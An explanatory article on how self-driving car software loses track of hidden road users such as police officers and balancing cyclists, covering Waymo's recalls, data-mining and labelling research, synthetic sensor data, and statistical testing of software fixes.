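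Public test scores are a poor guide to how often detectors miss these people. The nuScenes dataset has a separate label for wheelchair users, but its detection task leaves them out, so missing them doesn't lower a detector's official score. The dataset has about 500 labelled boxes around wheelchair users, compared with about 208,000 around adult pedestrians.

### A police officer hidden by crossing traffic

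The third collision happened on 8 May 2026 at an intersection where police officers were directing traffic by hand. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* describes it, drawing on Waymo's NHTSA filing for recall 26E087. An officer signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it stopped at the line. Crossing traffic then came between the car and the officer. When the intersection appeared clear, the car drove in and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction.

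Waymo began sending out corrected software in mid-September. It finished on 6 November and filed the recall on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The recall covers 4,488 cars with the company's fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems. Rivers (2026) wrote in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that this appeared to be its entire driverless fleet in the United States. As in the towed-pickup case, Waymo fixed the software before filing the recall. But the first cars received the fix about four months after the collision, whereas the Phoenix update had started within nine days. TecnoAndroid links the timing of the disclosure to discussions between NHTSA and Waymo about manual traffic signals.

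According to NHTSA's listing, as reported in 界面's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), a car that first stopped for an officer's signal might not remain stationary. The car had recognised the signal, because it obeyed. TecnoAndroid concluded that it then kept no memory of the gesture, and AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* says it "apparently forgot". These are the outlets' interpretations, as the listing describes only the behaviour.

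Several faults could produce that behaviour. The software might have deleted the officer's track once he was out of sight. It might have kept the track but applied the signal only while the gesture was visible. Or it might have let the signal expire after a fixed time, or treated a gap in the crossing traffic as permission to go. Keeping tracks of hidden people for longer would correct the first fault but might not correct the others.

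An officer's order to stop stays in force until he gives another, even if he lowers his arm and turns to face the other road. This differs from a person's position and speed, which change constantly, so that each new reading replaces the last. Software that reads only an officer's current posture could therefore make the same mistake even when he is in full view.

Other incidents suggest that cars can set off too early without losing sight of anyone. In a publication by the Police Executive Research Forum, an American police research body, an officer named Jones described problems with human traffic control in San Francisco. He said a Waymo car had stopped for one of his motorcycle officers at an intersection, then driven round him into a lane reserved for a motorcade. This is one officer's recollection, without data from the car, but nothing in it suggests that the motorcycle officer was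 hidden.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers a similar fault with school buses. Cars that had stopped, or were stopping, for a bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm could drive on before the lights went out or the arm folded back. In both recalls, the cars correctly decided to stop, but the rule for ending the stop was faulty.

By July 2026, NHTSA had already identified a pattern of robotaxis interfering with emergency workers and was demanding a solution from the companies, according to *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* (Moon, 2026). The hand-signal recall deals with one part of that pattern.

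The May collision also involved a second hidden road user, the vehicle behind the obstruction. The accounts include no earlier detection of it. If the car had never detected that vehicle, remembering past detections couldn't have helped, and the only protections were the officer's order and cautious driving near areas the car's sensors couldn't see.

A crash in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026 shows the same limit. According to NHTSA, a child ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school, and a Waymo car struck the child. Waymo said the injuries were minor. The company also said, as quoted in Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026), that the car detected the child immediately and slowed from 17 mph to under 6 mph (27 to under 10 km/h) before contact. If those speeds are right, braking removed nearly nine-tenths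 of the car's kinetic energy. The car had no earlier sighting of the child to remember, so the main way to do better would have been to approach more slowly.

### How long should software remember someone it cannot see?

Trackers have to drop objects they no longer detect, or they would keep listing people who left long ago. At an intersection, how long a tracker should wait before dropping someone depends on what is passing. A car 4.5 m long moving at 8 m/s hides a stationary officer for a little over half a second, while a bus 12 m long moving at 5 m/s hides him for 2.4 s. A tracker with a one-second limit would keep the officer while the car passed but drop him behind the bus. If the bus stopped in front of him, even a ten-second limit might be too short.

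A better method asks whether the sensors could have detected the person. Let p be the probability that he is still there and D the probability that a sensor sweep would detect him if he were. After a sweep that finds nothing,

new p = p × (1 − D) / (1 − p × D).

Suppose the software starts with p = 95% and has a clear view, so that D is 90%. One missed detection lowers p to 66%, a second to 16% and a third to 2%. At ten sweeps a second, the software can correctly conclude within 0.3 s that the officer has gone. If a bus blocks the view, D is zero and p stays at 95%, because a missed detection then gives no information about whether he is there. Software that kept D at 90% behind the bus would wrongly conclude within 0.3 s that he had gone.

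The software therefore has to estimate which parts of the scene each sensor can observe. It can do this from the lidar points, since a pulse that returns from the side of a bus can't have reached anything behind it. Partly hidden people are more difficult. If only an officer's head shows above a car, D might be 20%, so a missed detection should reduce p only slightly.

People can also leave while they are hidden. If they leave at random after an average time T, the chance that someone is still in the same place after t seconds is

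chance = e^(−t/T).

The next table uses assumed averages of ten minutes for an officer directing traffic and ten seconds for a pedestrian waiting at the kerb. A developer would have to estimate both from recordings.

| Time hidden | Officer still in place | Pedestrian still in place |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 s | 99.6% | 79% |
| 30 s | 95% | 5% |
| 5 min | 61% | Almost none |

A single time limit for all hidden people would therefore be too short for the officer or too long for the pedestrian. The road may be unsafe despite the pedestrian's low figures, because she may have stepped off the kerb into it. Walking at 1.5 m/s, she could be 3.6 m away by the time the bus has passed.

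When the view clears, the software should search the whole distance a hidden road user could have covered. A cyclist who sets off at 1 m/s² as soon as a van hides him is 4.5 m from his last known position after three seconds. A tracker that searches only within 1 m of that position will treat him as a new object when he reappears. It then loses his history, as Uber's software did each time it changed an object's class, and may also keep the old track as a phantom cyclist behind the van. With a wider search, though, the tracker may link him to another cyclist and give one rider the other's speed and heading.

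Remembering people for too long leads to needless stops. A car that waits for an officer who has already left holds up everyone behind it, possibly including an ambulance. With the ten-minute average from the table, a car that relied on elapsed time alone would have to wait 46 minutes to be 99% sure that the hidden officer had left. Such a long wait would be unacceptable, so a car with a longer memory also needs a way to check whether the officer's order still applies.

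The car can often get that information by waiting for the view to clear or by edging forward without entering the intersection. The officer may wave it on, or a working traffic light and normal traffic may show that he has left. Other drivers' behaviour is weaker evidence, because an officer may release one lane and hold another.

A car can also request help from a person. In an account of a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo told California's utilities regulator that its cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to proceed. The cars wait for a reply, which Waymo says usually comes promptly. In the affected area, 829 of its cars operated for at least part of the power cut.

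Such a system works less well when many cars need help at once. In a hypothetical case where 200 cars send a request in the same minute and 20 people each take 30 seconds to answer one, the last car waits five minutes. With any fixed number of staff, the delay grows as requests increase. More cautious software sends more requests, so making cars wait longer for hidden officers could also lengthen the queue for other cars.

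After a collision, elapsed time is an even poorer guide to whether a hidden person has moved away. Someone lying under the car may be unable to move, so the chance that she is still there hardly falls over time. The software should keep the car stationary until a sensor detects her somewhere else or a person at the scene checks under the car.

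## How do developers change the data, the labels and the models after such an error?

Developers must first find which part of the software failed, because fixing one part often doesn't fix another. They can compare the recorded class, speed, heading and forecast with what happened and look for the earliest mistake. After the Tempe crash, Uber could have trained its detector on thousands more pictures of people pushing bicycles. With that training, the detector would probably have reclassified Herzberg less often, but the tracker would still have discarded her history each time it did.

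Suppose the software changes an object's class at random, twice a second on average, and the forecast needs one second of unbroken history. The chance of a second without a change is e^(−2), or about 14%. Retraining that halves the number of changes raises this to 37%, and retraining that cuts them to a tenth raises it to 82%, which still leaves the forecast without a usable history nearly one time in five. Tracking code that keeps the old positions, as Uber's later version did, prevents this loss of history however often the class changes.

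The table matches common faults to the remedies most likely to help.

| What went wrong | Where to make the change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The detector misses a road user or gives the wrong class | Training data and label rules | Radar labels that count waiting cyclists as background |
| Different situations look alike in the readings the model uses | Model inputs, such as body posture or a longer series of readings | A rider with a foot down who looks like a pedestrian |
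| The track loses its history, or its speed jumps | Tracking code, including separate thresholds for starting and stopping | Uber's tracker in Tempe |
| Class and motion are right but the predicted path is wrong | Forecasting model and the goals it allows | People crossing away from a crosswalk |
| All the estimates are right but the car stops or sets off wrongly | Driving rules | A police officer's order that should have stayed in force |

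Forecasting errors take less work to correct with data than classification errors, because the recording shows what the cyclist did next. If the tracker followed the cyclist correctly, developers don't have to label the right answer by hand.

When a single network learns detection, tracking and driving together, engineers can't rewrite the tracking step separately. They have to change the training examples, the network's design or the training objective. The examples also have to be long enough, because a network trained only on two-second clips can't learn that an officer's signal still applies after ten seconds.

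### Searching a fleet's recordings

If the diagnosis points to missing data, developers look for scenes similar to the recorded failure but with other riders, bicycles, streets and light. A network trained repeatedly on one cyclist at one junction may learn to rely on the colour of his jacket or the wall behind him.

Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, described this work in 2019 as a "data engine". According to CleanTechnica's *Tesla’s Andrej Karpathy Talks Neural Networks & Tesla Autopilot* (2019), the team builds a dataset, trains the network, deploys it, notices errors, adds them to the training set and starts again. In one example Karpathy gave that year, the software detected a bicycle carried on a car as a separate object.

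When a car carries a bicycle on a rack, the detector correctly detects a bicycle, but the forecast then treats it as a cyclist riding at 50 km/h within touching distance of the car. To correct this, developers first need a label rule, such as drawing one box around the car and everything attached to it. They also need pictures of many kinds of rack and of cyclists who have stopped just behind a car. Without the pictures of cyclists, the network might learn to ignore any bicycle close to a rear bumper, including one whose rider is waiting at a red light.

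*Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign* describes how Tesla searched its fleet for partly hidden stop signs. The team trained a rough detector on the images it already had and sent it to customers' cars with instructions to return similar images. The cars sent back tens of thousands, which the team used to train a better detector.

A detector that is far too inaccurate for driving can still be useful for this kind of search. Suppose one image in 100,000 shows a cyclist balancing at a junction, and the detector finds 80% of these but also flags 0.1% of all other images. It would return 80 correct images and about 10,000 false ones from a set of ten million. A car that braked for every one of these detections would be unusable, but annotators can sort through them in a few days.

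By 2021, Tesla's fleet had 221 hand-written triggers for recording scenes that might be useful for training, according to the newsletter Dynamically Typed. Human annotators, old radar sensors and neural networks too slow to run in a car then labelled the images. In the abstract of a talk about its end-to-end software, posted on its *AI & Robotics* page, Tesla says it curates its training data from millions of customers' cars. The abstract gives no error rates, for cyclists or anything else, so it doesn't show how much the driving improved.

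Developers can also search recordings with written rules. Waymo built its dataset *WOD-E2E* (2025) by searching driving logs with a combination of such rules and AI models that interpret images and text. The search sorted the logs into 11 categories, one of which covers encounters with cyclists. To find cases like the one in Austin, a developer might search for every cyclist who stayed below 0.3 m/s for three seconds near a junction while the car braked at least twice.

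The weakness of this method is that its rules depend on labels produced by software. If the tracker recorded a balancing cyclist as rolling at 0.5 m/s, the search above would miss the case the developer wanted. Motional looks for scenes where the output of the car's software differs from that of a more powerful offline system. The offline system can use data recorded later, so it may label a pedestrian behind a tree at a moment when the car could not yet detect him. This comparison still misses scenes in which both systems make the same mistake.

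Other tools search by meaning. *Semantic-Drive* (Guillen-Perez, 2025) reports finding 96.6% of the relevant scenes in a test on nuScenes, compared with 47.5% for CLIP, a widely used model that matches pictures to text. *SearchAD* (2026) provides a public test for such tools, with more than 423,000 images and 90 rare categories, some of which appear fewer than 50 times. Both could help find unusual bicycles. A track stand is harder to find this way because a single picture may not show whether the rider is balancing or riding past, so the search has to cover a sequence of pictures.

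### Labelling, rebalancing and retraining

Once developers have found enough scenes, they label them under a consistent rule. Because the labelling software has the whole recording, it can use later movement to label earlier moments. If a woman rides up to a red light, waits and rides on, the software can label her a cyclist throughout the wait, even in sweeps that would not identify her on their own. This avoids the gap in radar datasets that label a waiting cyclist as background until she moves.

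In December 2021, Argo AI, a developer of self-driving systems, published guidelines with the League of American Bicyclists. Automotive Fleet's *Argo AI Launches AV Safety Guidelines to Curb Crashes with Bicyclists* (2021) reports that, under the guidelines, developers should make cyclists a core class and label bicycles in many positions, from many viewpoints and at many speeds. The Robot Report adds that the software should recognise recumbent and electric bicycles and use forecasting models made specifically for cyclists. Under the guidelines, developers should also allow for riders who yield at stop signs or walk their bicycles, and make the car slow down when a cyclist's intent, direction or speed is uncertain.

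These are sensible requests, but neither outlet reports any measured reduction in errors. A class for cyclists is also not enough on its own, since Uber's system already had one in Tempe.

Google had earlier faced a similar labelling question with motorcycles. Waymo's *Keeping motorcyclists safe* (2016) says the software learned to tell motorcycles from bicycles after the cars had encountered thousands of motorcycles, and that it could recognise motorcycle models that were new to it. The company gave no figures for this either.

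After labelling, developers usually have to rebalance the training set, because even a successful search adds few unusual examples compared with the ordinary ones. For example, if a set contains 99,000 moving cyclists and 1,000 stopped ones, drawing each stopped cyclist ten times as often during training raises their share of the examples drawn from 1% to about 9%.

Rebalancing can create new errors. A forecasting model trained on a much higher share of stopped riders than a car would meet may start to predict that slow cyclists will stop, so the car reacts late when one sets off. Developers can limit this by oversampling stopped riders for the detector but keeping realistic proportions for the forecasting model. Further training on new scenes can also make a network worse at what it already did well. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) examines this kind of forgetting in driving models.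 Developers usually guard against it by mixing plenty of old scenes with the new ones.

The developers then compare the old and new networks on scenes that neither has trained on. These scenes should show different places and riders from the training data, because two neighbouring sweeps of the same person are nearly identical and a network can do well on one by memorising the other. The test also needs enough cases to distinguish an improvement from chance. If the old network finds 80 of 100 stopped cyclists, the sampling error is about four percentage points, so a rise to 83 could easily be chance. The test should include moving cyclists and parked bicycles, because a network could find more stopped cyclists simply by labelling every bicycle as one.

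### How Waymo scores rarity

Labelling is expensive, so developers want to label scenes that will improve the network. In *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*, Jiang, Najibi and colleagues (2022) at Waymo studied how to choose scenes with unusual members of a familiar class, such as oddly shaped vehicles or pedestrians in Halloween costumes. Counting the objects in each class doesn't reveal these, because a flatbed trailer and a small car both count as vehicles.

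The researchers distinguish rare objects from hard ones. A car 80 m away behind a hedge is hard to detect because few laser pulses reach it, and training on thousands more such examples won't supply the missing points. An unusual trailer in plain view may be easy to detect once the network has trained on a few. A detector tends to be unsure in both cases, so low confidence alone is a poor guide to what needs labelling.

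Their method starts with a detector trained on a small, fully labelled part of the data. For each object it finds, the researchers take the network's internal description, a long string of numbers, and reduce it to ten numbers, written x. They then train a second model, called a normalizing flow, to estimate how densely the known objects cluster around any point x. The rarity score is

rarity = −log p(x),

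where p(x) is the estimated density. An object in a region a thousand times sparser than another's scores about 6.9 higher.

The flow finds the density by converting x, through a reversible function, into a point z in a simple bell-shaped distribution:

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det(dz/dx)|.

A standard formula gives the density at z. Its last term corrects for how much the function stretches or squeezes the space around x.

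Annotators then label the whole track of the highest-scoring object, which costs less than labelling it frame by frame. The program removes other detections of that object and moves to the next one on the list until the budget runs out. A stronger offline model labels everything else.

The team tested this on the Waymo Open Dataset. They kept the labels for 10% of the recordings, hid the rest, and chose 1,268 of the remaining tracks, about 3%, to label. They used vehicles longer than 7 m to represent rare objects. These vehicles made up 2.6% of tracks chosen at random and 13.7% of those chosen because five separately trained detectors disagreed on them. Also excluding distant objects and those with few lidar points raised the share to 24.6%. Choosing by density score instead gave 30.6%, or 31.9% with the same exclusions.

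A detector that used the automatic labels but no extra human ones had an average precision of 43.6 for large vehicles. The combined method raised this to 57.1, which is the 31% relative improvement the paper reports. A detector trained on all the human labels reached 60.2. The tests of random selection used a weaker automatic labeller, so they don't show how much of the gain came from choosing rare tracks and how much from labelling more tracks.

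Jiang and colleagues also tried choosing the tracks on which the detector had made mistakes or lacked confidence. Precision for large vehicles was 34.1, slightly lower than the 35.5 from random selection. This is a reason for caution about the simplest version of the data engine, in which developers feed every error back into training. Many errors come from objects that the sensors hardly reached, and these take the place of cases from which a network could learn.

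With a labelling budget of 6% instead of 3%, the researchers matched the fully labelled detector on large vehicles when a detection had to overlap the true box by 50%. When the required overlap was 70%, the fully labelled detector scored 45.8 and their versions scored between 41.5 and 44.3. Results for pedestrians were weaker. After the team labelled a further 10% of pedestrian tracks, precision on the rarest 5% of pedestrians was 6.0, compared with 3.8 with random selection and 11.1 with all the labels.

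The paper has no results for cyclists, and its rarity score would probably miss someone like Tatum. The detector works from a single lidar sweep, in which a balancing rider may look much like one riding past. He is unusual because he stays in the same place for a long time. To find him, developers would have to calculate the score from several seconds of movement.

### Searches that use language

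Ye, Meyer and colleagues at Cruise (*VLMine*, 2024) used an AI model that interprets pictures to describe any uncommon vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists in camera images, then turned the descriptions into keywords. They scored each scene by its least common keyword, so one unusual object could make a crowded street worth labelling.

Using the same shares of labelled data as the Waymo team, they reached an average precision of 38.0 for vehicles at least 8 m long, compared with 27.1 for the method they tested against. For pedestrians no taller than 1.4 m, the score rose from 15.2 to 18.7, but for those up to 1.2 m it fell from 10.4 to 9.6. Combining the two methods gave higher scores for both groups of pedestrians, 21.6 and 11.6. The language model also made some mistakes, such as describing a yellow wall as a yellow truck.

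In their comparison, Ye and colleagues call the rival method D-REM, Waymo's name for its density score, but describe it as disagreement among five detectors. Their figures may therefore be weak evidence of how a language search compares with Waymo's best method.

In a more recent study, *Concept-based Explainable Data Mining with VLM for 3D Detection*, Tsujimoto (2025) cut objects out of more than 40,000 nuScenes images and used statistical tests to pick out about 10,000 unusual ones. A language model captioned these, and the program selected scenes whose captions matched "bicycle" or "motorcycle". Tsujimoto then trained a lidar detector on different selections from the dataset. The table gives the detector's average precision.

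| Training data | Bicycles | Motorcycles | Average of all classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 10% | 4.3 | 24.8 | 39.6 |
| Random 20% | 7.5 | 31.1 | 43.3 |
| Random 10% plus targeted 10% | 11.2 | 34.6 | 44.7 |
| All the data | 37.4 | 55.3 | 56.3 |

For the same amount of data, the targeted search raised the score for bicycles by 3.7 points, an increase of about half. It lowered the score for buses by 1.6 points and barely changed the score for pedestrians. Training on all the data gave more than three times the targeted score, so the search made better use of a small labelling budget but was far from a substitute for the other 80% of the data.

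Tsujimoto compared the method only with random selection and left other selection methods for later work. The nuScenes bicycle class also includes bicycles without riders, so the higher score doesn't show whether the detector got better at detecting cyclists waiting at a junction or bicycles locked to a fence.

*HeAL3D* (Rivera, Prabhakaran and Lienkamp, 2025) reports matching the average precision of a fully trained detector on KITTI with 24% of the samples, chosen partly by distance and number of lidar points. That average can likewise hide a poor result for stopped riders.

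### Adding body posture as an input

More training examples help only if the sensor data contain something that distinguishes the cases the model confuses. Labeling key points, which mark joints such as hips, knees and ankles, adds the posture that a bounding box leaves out.

The next table shows how posture could help tell apart people who are easily mistaken for one another. Its distinctions come from the shape of a bicycle and the human body, not from any company's published rules.

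| Person | Feet | Knees | Hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing pedestrian | Both on the road | Nearly straight | Usually by the sides |
| Wheelchair user | Usually on footrests | Bent at about 90° | On the wheels or in the lap |
| Cyclist waiting with a foot down | One on the road, one on a pedal | One straight, one bent | On the handlebars |
| Cyclist in a track stand | Both on the pedals, about 27 cm up | Slightly bent | On the handlebars |
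| Person walking a bicycle | Stepping along the road | Bending in turn | On the handlebars or saddle |

The feet are the best clue to a track stand but also among the hardest parts to measure. If the lidar beams are 0.2° apart, only about two fall between the pedals and the road at 40 m, so the software needs a clear camera image at that distance.

Key points could also reduce motion errors. When a balancing rider turns the handlebars, the centre of the box can shift, but his hips stay almost where they were. A tracker that followed the hips would have been less likely to classify Tatum as setting off, at least if he was rocking the bicycle rather than rolling it.

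Waymo says its cars estimate key points in three dimensions for all nearby road users. According to the company, the direction of a person's head often shows where they plan to go, while their body shows where they are already heading. It says posture also helps the software recognise someone propelling a wheelchair and people who are partly hidden, such as someone stepping out of a car with only a leg visible. Waymo developed its own way of labelling joints for this. It reports high precision but gives no figures, and it does not compare its forecasts with and without key points.

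### Staging scenes that are hard to find

If a fleet seldom records a situation, developers can stage it. Waymo's Nathaniel Fairfield told WGBH that he once asked a group of Google staff to spend their lunch break cycling around a self-driving car. The car recorded how the bicycles moved, so nobody had to search for examples afterwards.

Those riders were circling, so the session probably collected few examples of people standing still. A team could easily stage the missing case. If 20 riders each balanced for 30 seconds at five distances and eight angles to the car, a lidar turning ten times a second would record 240,000 sweeps in under seven hours. All of those sweeps would show the same 20 people, probably in one car park. A network could learn their clothes and the background, so the team would still need recordings from real streets to test it. Staff who know that a car is recording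 them may also behave differently from commuters.

### Generating artificial scenes

Developers can also generate the sensor readings. Waymo's World Model, introduced in February 2026, produces matching camera images and lidar points (Waymo, 2026). It is built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system that creates interactive 3D environments. Engineers can change the car's route, place other road users and alter the weather or time of day with a written instruction. They can also turn ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded.

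Waymo's examples of simulated scenes include a tornado, an elephant and a pedestrian dressed as a T-rex. None includes a cyclist, although in one simulation the car steers around motorcyclists. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reported that the company uses the scenes for training. Waymo says the system prepares its cars for rare situations, but it has not given a measured gain in detection, forecasting or driving.

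*M4World* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports a gain from artificial clips, made with a generator developed at the Chinese company Meituan. The detector had missed almost all trucks carrying large trees, whose branches hid most of the vehicle from behind. Meituan had fewer than five recordings of such trucks in hundreds of thousands of hours of driving. The researchers adapted the generator to these recordings, produced 500 artificial clips and added them to 50,000 real ones. The share of these trucks that the detector found (its recall) rose from 1.0% to 69.7%, while its precision on ordinary objects stayed almost the same.

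The improvement is large, but the test contained only 99 labelled boxes. Since real recordings were so scarce, those boxes probably show only a few trucks, perhaps similar to the ones the generator had copied. Recall also doesn't count false alarms, so the figure doesn't show whether the detector began to mistake roadside trees for trucks.

There is less evidence about artificial cyclists. *OpenLongTail* (2026) tests driving models trained with generated data and has a category for cyclists. In those scenes, models trained on two of its data mixtures scored 0.691 and 0.689 with no collisions, so the test barely distinguishes the mixtures.

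A generated rider can look convincing and still produce the wrong sensor readings. Cheng and colleagues used an AI model to check crops from their camera images. It recognised the intended kind of object in 90.6% of the generated crops and 95.4% of the real ones. When it compared the object with the picture the generator was supposed to follow, it found a match in 62.7% of the generated crops and 87.0% of the real ones. The researchers used only crops at least 100 pixels across on the shorter side, which excludes most distant cyclists, and these checks did not cover the lidar points.

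Bicycles are likely to be especially hard to reproduce in generated lidar. M4World represents a lidar sweep as an image in which each pixel holds a distance, and compresses it with the same network that it uses for video. If a bicycle frame is 20 m away and the wall behind it is 60 m away, blurring the boundary between them may produce a distance of 40 m, which puts a point in empty air. This would affect only the outline of a car, but a bicycle is nearly all outline. A detector trained on such data could therefore learn to recognise stray points that a real sensor doesn't produce, or miss the thin pattern that a real sensor does produce.

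If an engineer fixes an artificial cyclist's box in one place, the generated readings may also lack the few centimetres of jitter that real ones have. A network trained on them could learn that a stopped cyclist has a speed of exactly zero, and mistake the jitter in real readings for a cyclist setting off. Adding random noise to each reading would help only a little, because real errors often drift in one direction for several readings as the car moves. Developers would have to copy that pattern from recordings of real cyclists who were waiting.

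## How is a correction tested before and after release?

After engineers change the training data, the model or the tracking code, they have to show that the new software corrects the original mistake without adding others. Thorough testing starts with the recording of the event and ends with the whole fleet.

| Step | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the recorded event (resimulation) | The original mistake is still there | A mistake in a slightly different scene |
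| Vary the event | The correction works only for one rider, distance or speed | Errors in how the simulator imitates sensors and people |
| Run a permanent set of past failures | The change has brought back an old mistake | Situations that nobody has recorded |
| Drive on a closed course | Delays and sensor faults in the real car | Rare situations, because each run takes minutes |
| Release to part of the fleet | Common problems on real streets | Problems too rare to occur in the miles driven so far |
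| Monitor the whole fleet | Rare problems | Problems that neither the car nor anyone outside reports |

### Why a replay can mislead

A resimulation is a fair test at first, because the new software receives exactly the sensor readings it would have received on the road. Engineers can check whether it now gets the class, speed and forecast right at the moment the old version went wrong.

The replay becomes less reliable once the new software drives differently. If the old software braked at a constant rate a and the new software keeps its speed, the recorded and simulated cars move apart by

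difference = a × t² / 2.

If a simulated car's acceleration differs from the recorded car's by 3 m/s², the two are 1.5 m apart after one second and 6 m apart after two. The recorded laser points show the cyclist from the recorded car's position. From the simulated car's position, the lidar would have reached other parts of the bicycle, or a parked van might have hidden it completely.

The recorded people also can't respond to what the new software does. Suppose a driver was following the test car at 40 km/h with a gap of 15 m, and the new software brakes at 3 m/s² where the old software drove on. The simulated car stops after 3.7 s and 21 m. In that time the recorded driver, who had no reason to brake, covers 41 m and hits it from behind. The simulation therefore shows a crash that an attentive driver would probably have avoided.

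A replay of the Austin encounter could also mislead because the recorded Tatum can't react to the new software. If the software let him go first, the recording would still show him balanced at his stop line, waiting for the car. Neither would move, although the real Tatum would probably have ridden off.

Uber's successful replay of the Tempe crash is most reliable about when the software recognised Herzberg, because the car had not yet started to brake. The rest of the replay depends on the assumption that, as the car slowed, she would have kept walking in the same way.

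Developers can replace the recorded people with simulated ones who react to the car, but the result then depends on how realistic they are. If developers train them on the same recordings as the car's forecasting model, the simulated cyclists will tend to do what that model predicts, and the test will be too easy. The test should therefore include riders who ignore the car, hesitate halfway or set off out of turn.

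### A test for a balancing cyclist

To test a correction for track stands at a four-way stop where the car has the right of way, engineers could vary the scene as follows.

| Factor | Settings |
|---|---|
| Distance from the car | 5, 10, 20 and 40 m |
| Direction the bicycle faces | Eight directions, 45° apart |
| Wobble | None, handlebars only, a roll of 2 cm, a roll of 10 cm |
| Feet | Both on the pedals, one on the ground |
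| Light | Daylight, low sun, street lighting |
| Occlusion | Fully visible, lower half hidden, coming back into view |
| What the rider does next | Stays, sets off at 1 m/s², creeps forward at 0.4 m/s, sets off and stops again |

These settings give 9,216 combinations. Running them all on a closed course would take about 460 hours at three minutes each, so the team could run the full set in simulation and stage 300 of them with a real car, which would take about 15 hours. The staged runs should include the cases where the simulator is least reliable, such as a distant bicycle seen from the front.

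In three of the four final actions, the rider moves. If the rider never moved, software that treated every slow cyclist as parked would get a perfect score. The team should also choose a random moment for the rider to set off and give the signal through an earpiece. Riders who chose their own moment would usually wait until the car had stopped, so the test would contain few conflicts.

Engineers can test a correction with real riders balancing on their bikes while the car stays at its stop line, because they can score the car's estimates without letting it drive. When the car moves, a motorised dummy can replace the rider, since nobody should have to ride in front of a car that may fail to yield. A dummy on a platform doesn't correct its balance as a person does, so the engineers would have to program its wobble from recordings of real riders.

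Testers also need a separate measurement of the bicycle's position, for example from a positioning device accurate to a centimetre. If they used the car's own tracker as the reference, they would not detect its error when it reported a still bicycle as rolling.

The test needs separate scores for needless stops and late yielding. A needless stop occurs when the rider stays still and the car brakes or fails to take its turn within, say, three seconds. Late yielding occurs when the rider sets off and the car has to brake harder than 3 m/s² or passes within 1.5 m of the bicycle. The next table gives invented results for three versions of the software, with 300 trials of each kind.

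| Version | Needless stops | Late yielding | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old software | 120 | 2 | 122 |
| New version A | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| New version B | 24 | 1 | 25 |

Version A has the fewest errors in total, but it yields late six times as often as the old software. Version B still annoys some cyclists and the drivers behind the car, but it removes four-fifths of the needless stops with no sign of extra danger. Version B is therefore the better choice, even though adding the two columns together would favor Version A.

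Engineers should also record the class, speed and predicted movement that the car assigns to the road user in each trial, because a car can pass a test for the wrong reason. If it drives on because it has labelled the balancing rider a signpost, it will avoid a needless stop but fail when he moves.

### How many clean trials are enough?

Even a perfect result leaves some doubt. If the software fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is

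chance of no failures = (1 − p)^n.

The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%. For small p, solving the equation gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

If corrected software passes 300 trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be about 1%. This figure comes from the "rule of three", which sets the upper 95% confidence limit at three divided by the number of trials. Software that fails once in 100 trials on average would pass all 300 about 5% of the time. At a 1% failure rate, a fleet that met 1,000 balancing cyclists a week would misjudge about ten of them. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the team would need about 30,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in 300 trials raises the upper limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

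The rule applies only to independent trials. Suppose 20 riders each do 15 runs, and the software either always fails or never fails for a given rider. The 300 runs then count as only 20 independent trials, and the failure rate among riders could be as high as 14%. Rerunning one simulation 300 times with identical inputs and no random variation adds no information after the first run.

The trials also have to resemble what the cars encounter on the road. If a team divides 300 clean trials equally among daylight, low sun and street lighting, it has only 100 for each, and the failure rate under street lighting could still be 3%. After correcting a failure, the team has to run new trials on the new software. It can't just rerun the trial that exposed the failure and count the set as clean.

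### Checking that a change hasn't broken something else

Developers run every new software version on a growing set of past failures, a practice called regression testing. Waymo's school-bus recall shows why this is needed. The company's cars had a feature that kept them from holding up priority vehicles such as buses. According to Waymo's filing, this feature caused no trouble around stopped school buses until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes drove on because its software treated it as being in the bus's way.

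The feature and the new forecasting method may each have worked well in separate tests, but the fault appeared when they worked together. A useful test would therefore have placed a car behind a school bus with its stop arm out and checked that the car stayed there until the arm folded back. The filing doesn't list the tests Waymo ran before the August release.

Regression sets have weaknesses. If random variation in a simulator gives each of 1,000 scenes a 0.1% chance of failing for no important reason, a sound version of the software will fail at least one scene 63% of the time. Engineers who often see such failures may start to dismiss real ones. Developers also adjust their software until it passes, so after many releases a perfect score mainly reflects tuning to those scenes. And a recording from an older car may be a poor match for a newer one with different sensors.

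### Releasing the software in stages

If the new version passes, the developer can install it in part of the fleet first. The number of miles those cars drive limits what this stage can show. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reported that Waymo's fleet drove about 2 million miles a week. In a fleet that size, 5% of the cars would drive about 100,000 miles a week. If their new software had a fault that appeared on average once in 100,000 miles, there would be a 37% chance of no incidents in the first week. With the software in every car, there would be about 20 incidents a week. By the rule of three, the 5% would need to drive 300,000 miles without an incident, which would take three weeks, before the developer could be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 100,000 miles.

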